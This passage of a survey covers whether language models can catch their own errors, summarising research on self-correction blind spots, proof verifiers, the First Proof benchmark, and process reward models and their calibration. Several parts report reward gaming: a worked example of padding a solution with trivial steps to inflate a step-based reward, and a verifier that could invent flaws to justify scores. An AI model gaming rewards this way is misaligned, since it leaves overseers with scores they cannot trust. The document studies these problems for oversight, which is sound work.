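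Some of the objections that the researchers counted as false alarms identified real errors. The researchers looked at 20 solutions that GPT-5 had rejected and the human graders had accepted. Nine contained a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had minor flaws, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

### What has changed since 2023

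In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models did not improve their answers to reasoning problems by self-correction alone. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, note that many apparent successes depended on outside signals, such as a failed software test or a message that the answer was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such a message reveals the correct answer.

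Even with that help, models in 2025 often repeated their mistakes. Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models to write trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying published examples. Of the first 256 questions, 59 met the rules. The researchers told the models which questions had failed, asked them to explain what went wrong and let them try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but in 97 of the 120 cases where the researchers had classified the original fault, the retry had the same kind of fault. Some repetition would happen by chance if one kind of fault were very common. Models trained to reason did not improve more than the others.

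The main change since 2023 is that developers now train models on long traces that include mistaken steps and corrections. Some developers also reward models for finding flaws in their own work. More recent experiments test whether this training has taught models to detect their errors or only to write as though they were checking.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't see what is wrong, or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is in the model's own reply, and the model continues writing from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message. Tsui then calculated

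blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer after 60% of the user's errors but only 15% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

The errors ranged from simple ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to real mistakes from maths solutions written by models. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could often correct the same error when it seemed to come from a user, so missing knowledge can't explain why they missed it in their own work.

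Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer when the error was in their own reply.

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

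Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In five datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces from one of these two datasets cut its blind spot by 76.0%. The model got better at correcting maths errors even though more than 98% of the traces were not about maths, so it had probably learned to check its work rather than learned more maths.

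### What inserted errors show about natural ones

When someone inserts an error into a model's reply, it is usually one the model wouldn't have made. A model that can add will rarely write 1 + 1 = 3, and if someone inserts that, the model can still work out the right sum. But when a model writes 5284 for the square of 72 on its own, whatever caused the slip may cause it again when the model checks its work.

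Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch these errors earlier but did not use it. The rest are ambiguous, because a model may lack the fact that would reveal the error or may make the same mistake twice. The 64.5% figure is therefore good evidence that models can overlook errors they are able to correct, but a poor estimate of how often they do so in normal use.

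There are two other reasons for caution about the effect of "Wait". An inserted answer often comes where a reply would naturally end, so part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop writing, which "Wait" overrides. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which was the 5% in the earlier calculation.

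### How seldom reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models gain by continuing to work after they reach an answer. They used 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks judged 94% correct. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same trace.

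More than 90% of these reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

These figures make reflection look a little less useful than it is. When the first answer is already right, checking can't improve it. If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, the gain is only three points, but the model has fixed a net 15% of its wrong first answers. The study also counts only corrections made after a first complete answer. If a model writes 5284, notices the mistake and changes it to 5184 before adding the digits, the study treats that correction as part of the first answer.

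This may help explain why reasoning models corrected inserted errors so well but rarely overturned their own answers. A model may already have fixed the errors it can detect before it states an answer, so that mostly undetectable ones remain.

Training models on more reflection improved their first answers much more than their later corrections. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces short after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version. Compared with the shortest traces, the longest raised the accuracy of the first answer by 3.75 percentage points on average, but the contribution of later reflection by only 0.3 points. The chance that a trained model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed at about 4–6%, whatever share of its training examples contained such a correction.

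The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking should be more useful. A long passage of checking is therefore poor evidence that the model found the question difficult or examined the hardest step.

### When a model voices doubt

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why words such as "Wait" help. They distinguish corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from corrections prompted by doubt alone. Models without reasoning training successfully corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of attempts, almost always after a visible problem. In reasoning models, 22–35% of corrections began with doubt alone. Such corrections matter because many wrong traces, such as the one that starts from 74, contain no contradiction.

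To test whether the words themselves have an effect, the researchers took failed traces from two Qwen3 models without reasoning training. They cut each trace off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue, either with nothing added or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase did not identify any error, but with it the models recovered about 15% of the failed attempts. They would have recovered some of these anyway, because the cut often came before the mistake. The clearest evidence comes from the cuts at 90%, where the models almost never recovered without an added phrase. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" also worked, although it isn't a request to check anything.

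Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a model's internal doubt has no effect until the model writes it down, because each new word depends on the text so far. That claim is too strong, because a transformer can also pass on information from its activations at earlier positions, even if it hasn't put that information into words. The experiment fits a more modest explanation just as well, which is that an expression of doubt in training text usually comes before someone rechecks their work, so writing one makes rechecking more likely.

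An overseer also can't rely on a model's expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", to find errors. When four reasoning models questioned a step without any visible problem, the trace had gone wrong only 24.4% of the time on average, ranging from 15.8% for the worst model to 37.3% for the best.

### Training a model to admit flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write and check mathematical proofs. The work started from the problem that rewarding right answers doesn't ensure sound reasoning, and that many proofs have no final answer to mark. The researchers found that when a model was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

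First, they trained a verifier, a model that lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score. A complete proof scores 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score s′ was to theirs:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Unlike models that score every step, it judges the proof as a whole.

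The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reasons, so the second part was a check on the verifier. Mathematicians rated its reports on whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and the researchers trained another model to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the model's rating. The model's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.

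The third part trained the proof writer, which had to produce a proof followed by its own list of flaws and a score. When the format was correct, it earned

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own report)

With a sound report in every case where the model scores itself accurately, the rewards are:

| Proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
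| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof earns more reward by reporting that it failed than by claiming success, but it earns the most by fixing the flaws before it finishes. However, the score it gives itself is not a calibrated probability, because the reward falls in proportion to the error in that score. A model with a 60% chance of having a complete proof and a 40% chance of having a worthless one maximizes its expected reward by scoring itself 1. *CALIBER*'s squared penalty would lead it to report 0.6.

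As the proofs improved, the researchers needed harder examples to train the verifier. They ran the verifier on each new proof many times and used the checking model to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, the labels produced this way replaced human labels entirely.

The final model wrote and checked its own proofs, and mathematicians graded them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and it usually identified the real flaws in its other proofs.

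This is much better evidence for self-checking than a change in how often a model writes "Wait", but it took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks in total, before the first round of revisions. The results also concern competition problems, which require few obscure facts, while proofs in research often depend on results from other papers.

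### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI on problems that have come up in mathematicians' own research. For the first round, in February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten problems that the mathematicians had solved but not yet shared publicly. In preliminary tests, the mathematicians gave public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro one attempt at a problem, with no follow-up. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed.

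OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model. Its staff suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, used ChatGPT to help with verification, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five attempts as probably correct. The company initially thought a sixth, on problem 2, was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analyses. Checks by models and people had missed the flaw in that attempt. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet.

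For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and three harnesses, which are programs that call models many times to write, check and revise an answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

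Referees repeatedly found that the solutions handled routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". One system, trying to prove a false statement, added an unnecessary assumption and spent most of its effort verifying it. Counting the steps it checked would have made this look like careful work.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which one part writes proofs and another criticises them. In earlier trials, this checking helped with some problems, which reached an accepted solution only after several rounds. On other problems, the system kept patching one flaw without getting closer to a complete proof. The system's June run cost about $3,200, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone.

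In the third round, in October 2026, wrong answers lost marks, so a system could do better by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven for $36. Checking and revision probably account for part of the difference, though ProofCouncil also used other models. Even with checking, a harness built on Kimi K3, a weaker model whose weights are public, made major errors in every solution it submitted, at a cost of about $2,000.

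First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, left some problems unanswered. A useful self-check should sometimes lead a system to withhold an answer, but judging whether Siege withheld the right proofs would require grading them.

OpenAI's release of mathematical results that same month is a larger test of which errors frontier systems can filter out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. That failure rate is far lower than February's, although some errors take longer to find. Self-checking can't fully explain the low rate, because 42% of the results came with a proof that a separate program had checked.

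### Whether self-checking can expose a wrong fact

To expose a false fact, a model has to do more than repeat its working, for example by approaching the fact from another direction. Suppose it has stored 74 as hafnium's atomic number. If it checks which element has that number, it may answer "tungsten", and two elements can't share an atomic number. Recalling that hafnium comes right after lutetium would then suggest that hafnium's number is the wrong one. But if the model has stored nothing that conflicts with the false fact, checking its own work won't expose the error.

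The citations in First Proof are a practical example, because whether a paper contains a certain theorem is a matter of fact. In June, some solutions cited papers for results they did not contain, even though the harnesses tried to check citations. Referees flagged incorrect citations in six of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and two of ProofCouncil's nine. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The harness seems to have helped, but its systems could fetch papers, so they were partly looking up the answer and not only checking their own work.

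A checker that lacks a fact can also reject a correct answer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that examined a valid solution to one of February's problems and failed to approve it in three runs. Mathematicians working on that problem usually assume that the groups can be written as matrices, but this isn't true of all such groups. The researchers then gave the agent this convention and a sketch of the reference solution. The agent raised another objection after finding a different definition online, but correctly dismissed the objection. Because the agent received the convention and the sketch together, the convention may not fully explain the change.

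### What a passed check is worth to an overseer

The probability that an answer is right after it passes a check depends heavily on how often the answers were right to begin with. In the first example, a pass raises that probability from 0.82 to 0.96. If only two answers in ten were right, as in First Proof's February tests, a pass from the same check would raise it from 0.20 to just 0.54. Hard questions therefore need a much better check, and the model is also more likely to repeat its mistake on them.

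Passing the check also changes which kind of error an answer is more likely to contain. Suppose that 100 of the 180 wrong answers in the first example come from false facts and 80 from bad reasoning. Suppose also that the model checks each answer by redoing the reasoning, which catches 80% of the reasoning errors but rejects only 5% of the answers based on false facts, the same rate as for right answers.

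| | Right | Knowledge error | Reasoning error | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 820 | 100 | 80 | 82% |
| Passed | 779 | 95 | 16 | 88% |
| Rejected | 41 | 5 | 64 | 37% |

Passing now raises the probability only to 0.88. False facts cause 56% of the errors before the check and 86% of those that remain after it. An overseer with time for one more test should therefore look up the facts in an answer that passed, and have someone rework the reasoning in one that failed. The rates in this example are invented, and none of these studies measured such rates separately for errors with known causes.

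## Scoring reasoning one step at a time

When a model checks its own work, it may repeat the mistake it is looking for. Developers can instead train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. An overseer can then check the steps with low scores. The scores may also help tell missing knowledge from mistaken reasoning, because a reader who knows which step is wrong can often see whether it states a fact or works something out.

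### What the labels record

Reward models learn from labelled solutions. In outcome supervision, the label records whether the final answer is right, which a computer can check against an answer key. In process supervision, each step has its own label, traditionally from a person who stops at the first mistake. How to label the steps after it is debatable. For example, the last step of the hafnium trace that ends in 19 adds the digits of 5284 correctly, so whether that step counts as right is a matter of convention.

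The two kinds of label differ most when a trace reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, as when a model swaps two digits of 5184:

| Step | Process label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| Hafnium's atomic number is 72 | Right | Right |
| 72 squared is 5814 | Wrong | Right |
| The digits add up to 18 | Wrong, because an earlier step is | Right |

The reward model reads the problem and the solution up to step t, and outputs a probability r_t that the label is "right". With y_t equal to 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, training reduces

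loss = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

With natural logarithms, a wrong step that scores 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one that scores 0.2 adds 0.22. An outcome reward model can use the same formula with outcome labels.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step.

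| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions by people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on worked solutions, but more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning steps. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer.

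The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model, and the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is small compared with how much the annotators disagreed. The outcome model learned only from final answers, but its scores matched the step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other fields, because bad steps in maths seldom lead to right answers.

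In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage for process supervision, using models built from GPT-4 and the harder problems of MATH. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had wrong final answers but that the current reward model rated highly.

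The score for a whole solution was the probability that every step was right:

score = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model's pick was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

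The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to label them in place of humans. The models trained on step labels still did better at every size of training set. They also did better than models trained on the large model's outcome labels, even though those labels took account of bad reasoning behind right answers. Knowing where a solution went wrong therefore seems to help more than knowing only that it went wrong. OpenAI said in a post about the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond maths.

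### Where step labels come from now

Human labels are expensive, so developers have looked for other sources. The most common method, which Subhnil and colleagues used, counts how many sampled continuations from a step succeed. *SCAN* (2025) describes these labels as noisy and notes that some developers also ask other language models to judge each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a step scorer from final answers alone. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Min, Pang and colleagues score every token instead of every step, because free-form text often has no clear step boundaries.

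The main test of step scorers still relies on human labels. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level maths training find the first error, if any, in 3,400 model-written solutions. The researchers kept a label only if three experts agreed, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions. The experts became so hesitant on olympiad problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions.

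Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, and to 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. Still, a right answer to a hard problem can be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the scorer must name the exact step, with accuracy on sound ones:

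F1 = 2 × flawed × sound / (flawed + sound)

A scorer that never finds an error gets an F1 of 0 on this test, however many sound solutions it approves. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1, and the best result came from a model trained with large-scale step supervision.

### Valid steps and promising steps

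A step score can measure either whether a step is valid or the model's chance of success from that step, called continuation value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves the name "process reward model" for scorers that measure validity and calls those that measure continuation value "value models". Labels from sampled continuations measure continuation value, even when developers use them to train a scorer to judge validity.

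Two invented traces for the hafnium question show how the measures part:

| Trace | Step | Valid? | Successes in 8 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hafnium's atomic number is 72 | Yes | 6 |
| A | 72 squared is 5284 | No | 5 |
| A | Check: 4900 + 280 + 4 = 5184, so the square is 5184 | Yes | 8 |
| A | 5 + 1 + 8 + 4 = 18 | Yes | 8 |
| B | Hafnium's atomic number is 72 | Yes | 6 |
| B | 72 squared is 64 × 81 | Yes | 1 |
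| B | 64 × 81 = 5174 | No | 0 |
| B | 5 + 1 + 7 + 4 = 17 | Follows from a wrong step | 0 |

In trace A, the model writes a wrong square but usually rechecks its squares, so its chances of reaching the right answer hardly fall. In trace B, it rewrites the square correctly but must then compute a product that it nearly always gets wrong.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn such counts into labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, which is 0.63 for the wrong step 5284 and 0.13 for the valid step 64 × 81. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so it marks both steps as right. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses another method on ProcessBench, judging a step by how much the score changes across it. With continuation values, this method would do worse here, because the largest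 drop in trace B comes at a valid step.

Human labels can mix the meanings too. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step with incorrect information, or one after which the model could not reach the solution "without undoing that step". The usual convention treats everything after the first error as wrong, so it would mark the correction in trace A as wrong. This matters more for reasoning models, which often write a wrong step and then fix it.

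To audit an argument, an overseer needs to know whether its steps are valid. Continuation value is more useful for deciding whether a model should continue or start again. Continuation value also depends on the model, since another model might multiply 64 by 81 easily.

### Scores that promise too much

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether step scores match the real chance of success. They had six models write solutions, sampled continuations from each step, and compared the success rate with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model. The scores were usually too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. The researchers then retrained only the scorer's final layer on 500 MATH questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after retraining for three of the models.

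| Model writing the solution | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Llama 3.2 1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a scorer that always predicted failure would also score about 0.004.

Some of the overestimation may arise because Qwen's developers wanted their scorer to judge whether a step is valid, and a valid step can deserve 0.95 even when the model has little chance of finishing the problem. The scorer also has no information about which model will continue from that step. Whatever the cause, anyone who reads the score as a chance of success will be misled.

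The error has practical costs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99), a model needs 7 attempts when each has a 0.5 chance of being right (p = 0.5) and 44 when p is 0.1. If the scorer gives 0.5 when the true chance is 0.1, the model makes only 7 attempts and has a 52% chance of getting at least one right. Park and colleagues saw this problem on MATH-500. When the original scores set the number of attempts, Llama 3.2 1B made about one attempt per problem and got 23% right, against 48% with a fixed 64 attempts. With the retrained scorer, it got 46% right using 64% as many attempts as the fixed number.

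The retrained scorer predicts several quantiles of the success probability to guard against overestimating it. The true value should lie above the 10% quantile about nine times in ten, so a cautious developer can plan with that quantile.

### A score with its own uncertainty

A scorer may report 0.75 because it has good evidence that three continuations in four will succeed, or because it has only a vague idea. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a scorer called BetaPRM to separate these cases. For each step it outputs a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over success probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve has a mean μ, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the curve is narrower. These set its two parameters:

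α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ

The training data record how many of N continuations succeeded. If K did, BetaPRM's prediction gave that result the probability

P(K of N) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N. B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. Training raises the probability of the observed counts.

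Suppose the scorer sets μ at 0.75 for a step with 16 continuations, the number in the data that Li and colleagues used:

| Concentration κ | α and β | Probability of 12 successes | Probability of 6 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 30 and 10 | 0.190 | 0.005 |

High concentration doubles the probability of the expected count but makes a surprising count almost six times less likely, so the scorer does best with a narrow curve only where its estimates tend to be accurate. An ordinary scorer is trained only on the success rate K/N, as if 12 successes in 16 meant the probability was exactly 0.75.

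Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on maths problems with pictures by having it choose from 16 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were correct 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than a standard scorer's, depending on the underlying model. Using the concentration to decide when to stop sampling cut the number of tokens by up to a third. BetaPRM was not much better than the standard scorer at finding wrong steps. Low concentration indicates uncertainty about how likely a solution is to succeed, which could come from an unfamiliar fact or a difficult derivation.

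### When the checker lacks the fact

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report some of the best recent results for step scoring. Their scorer, a "decision model" with 26 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions by giving a probability to each option, without writing any text. One question is whether a given step is correct. They average the answers over different orders of the options and then adjust the probability p with two numbers, a and b:

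calibrated score = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fit a and b on a small set of labelled solutions. On ProcessBench's 16,548 steps, they obtained these results:

| Scorer | AUROC | ECE before | ECE with 100 labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | – | 0.012 | 0.722 |
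| Same base model, read from its token probabilities | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.682 |

After their scores were adjusted using a hundred labels, all three scorers had a low ECE, so ECE hardly separates them. The adjustment stretches and shifts the scores without reordering them, so the decision model's AUROC stayed at 0.972. Its F1 is much lower than its AUROC because the model has to accept every sound step before the error and then stop at the erroneous step.

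The researchers also checked the flagged steps in 800 failed solutions from a small Qwen3 model. The model succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the flagged step and 6.9% of the time when it restarted just after. For steps chosen at random, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps therefore lowered the model's chance of success on average, although it sometimes recovered from them.

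Agnihotri and Kapoor found the scorer's weaknesses when they tested it on final answers in other subjects. Answers that it scored above 0.9 were right 87–94% of the time in maths, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time in programming and 76% in graduate-level science, where the figure is based on 49 answers. The researchers suggest that a model reading code without running it cannot identify which unusual input will make it fail, and that the science questions require knowledge that a model of this size lacks.

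These tests concerned whole answers, but a step scorer can fail in the same way. If it has also stored 74 as hafnium's atomic number, it will approve every line of the trace that ends in 22. A scorer's errors can have the same two causes as errors in the answers it checks, and each cause needs a different remedy. Running the code would expose the programming error, while finding the scientific one may require looking up the fact. Another hundred labels from programming reduced the scorer's ECE in that domain from 0.142 to 0.090, but this kind of adjustment only makes the scorer less confident and doesn't supply the missing fact.

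### False facts and bad inferences

Most step labels don't record why a step is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, so false facts and bad inferences get the same label. Zheng and colleagues listed mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors in their instructions, but didn't ask the experts to record the type because they considered sorting errors by type intractable. Min and colleagues' token scores don't separate causes either.

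Some datasets separate factual claims from inferences. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduced REVEAL, which sorts reasoning steps by type before judging them. Annotators compare factual claims, such as "hafnium's atomic number is 74", with passages from Wikipedia. For inferences, such as "74 squared is 5476", they judge whether the step follows from earlier ones.

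*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to distinguishing missing knowledge from faulty reasoning. Annotators found the first wrong step in models' solutions to science and logic problems and recorded the type of error. The dataset has 3,595 solutions, about half of them flawed. The table shows the share of errors of each type in five of its nine subjects, leaving out a small "other" category.

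| Subject | False outside knowledge | Contradicts the problem | Miscalculation | Bad inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| Computer science | 27.1% | 21.1% | 3.0% | 39.2% |
| Physics | 19.6% | 12.3% | 18.4% | 44.1% |
| Chemistry | 13.0% | 9.7% | 46.5% | 28.6% |
| Deductive logic | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

The logic problems include all the information needed to solve them, so the zero for outside knowledge reflects their design. The differences between the sciences are more informative. A reviewer with no other evidence would do better to check the facts first in a biology solution and the arithmetic first in a chemistry solution.

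However, scorers on the benchmark only have to give the number of the first wrong step, not its type. Sun and colleagues tested 22 models and found that they were much worse at this than at finding errors in maths. Process reward models tended to overlook errors, while general language models flagged too many. *LeanPRM* does give each failing step a type, but it covers proofs, and its types are kinds of mathematical error. LSR-Ben's labels could help train a scorer that reports false facts and bad inferences separately.

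Even that scorer would classify only the step, not why the model failed. Finding the cause would still require an experiment that gives the model either the fact or the reasoning steps.

### What step scores offer an overseer

A flagged step narrows the search for an error to one fact to look up or one inference to rework. But false alarms add up over a long trace, as they do over repeated readings. If each sound step had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, about a third of sound 20-step traces would contain at least one false alarm.

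An overseer can also use scores to help decide when a model shouldn't answer, without knowing what causes its errors. When Uesato and colleagues withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, the error rate fell from 14.1% for all answers to 2.7% for the rest.

### Training against the scores

Developers can also use step scores as rewards to train a model to write steps that score well. Uesato and colleagues saw a safety advantage in this. If people judge each action on its merits, a model gains nothing by manipulating later events to make the outcome look good. That advantage weakens when the step labels come from sampled continuations, because the reward again depends on outcomes.

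The model may learn to get high scores instead of reasoning well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is a learned judge, so a model can game it in ways that it can't game an exact check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about badly specified step rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite cases where models exploited process reward models, and note that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained R1 to reason, partly because of this risk.

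Their own step reward shows how gaming could work. It gives a failed solution partial credit for progress, the expected share of its n steps that come before the first error:

progress = q(no error) + Σ q(step k) × (k − 1) / n

Here q is the probability the scorer gives to each location. If the scorer is certain that the error is in step 3 of 4, progress is 0.5. If the model adds six trivial but valid steps at the start, the error moves to step 9 of 10 and progress rises to 0.8, though the reasoning is no better.

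Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of such padding in runs of 50 training steps, and longer failed solutions tended to earn less credit. On problems that the small Qwen3 model mostly failed, they added partial credit to the usual reward for right answers. The model then scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the usual reward alone, a difference well within chance. It scored 74.1% when the decision model supplied the whole reward without an answer key. On those hard problems, the scorer's average estimate of the chance of a right answer was 0.28, compared with a true figure of 0.17.

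*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also reports that none of the many step-reward designs tried helped, including judgements by other models and checks of intermediate values. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, 3.8% of right answers contained a wrong step after training against process scores, about the same as the 3.4% after training against outcome scores. The case for using step scores to choose between finished solutions is stronger than the case for using them to train a model.

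## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A process reward model scores the text of a solution, and the text may not show how the model got its answer. That suggests an argument against trusting a trace just because every step looks right:

1. A reader or step scorer sees only the text.
2. The text may differ from the computation that fixed the answer.
3. So a clean text does not show a clean computation.

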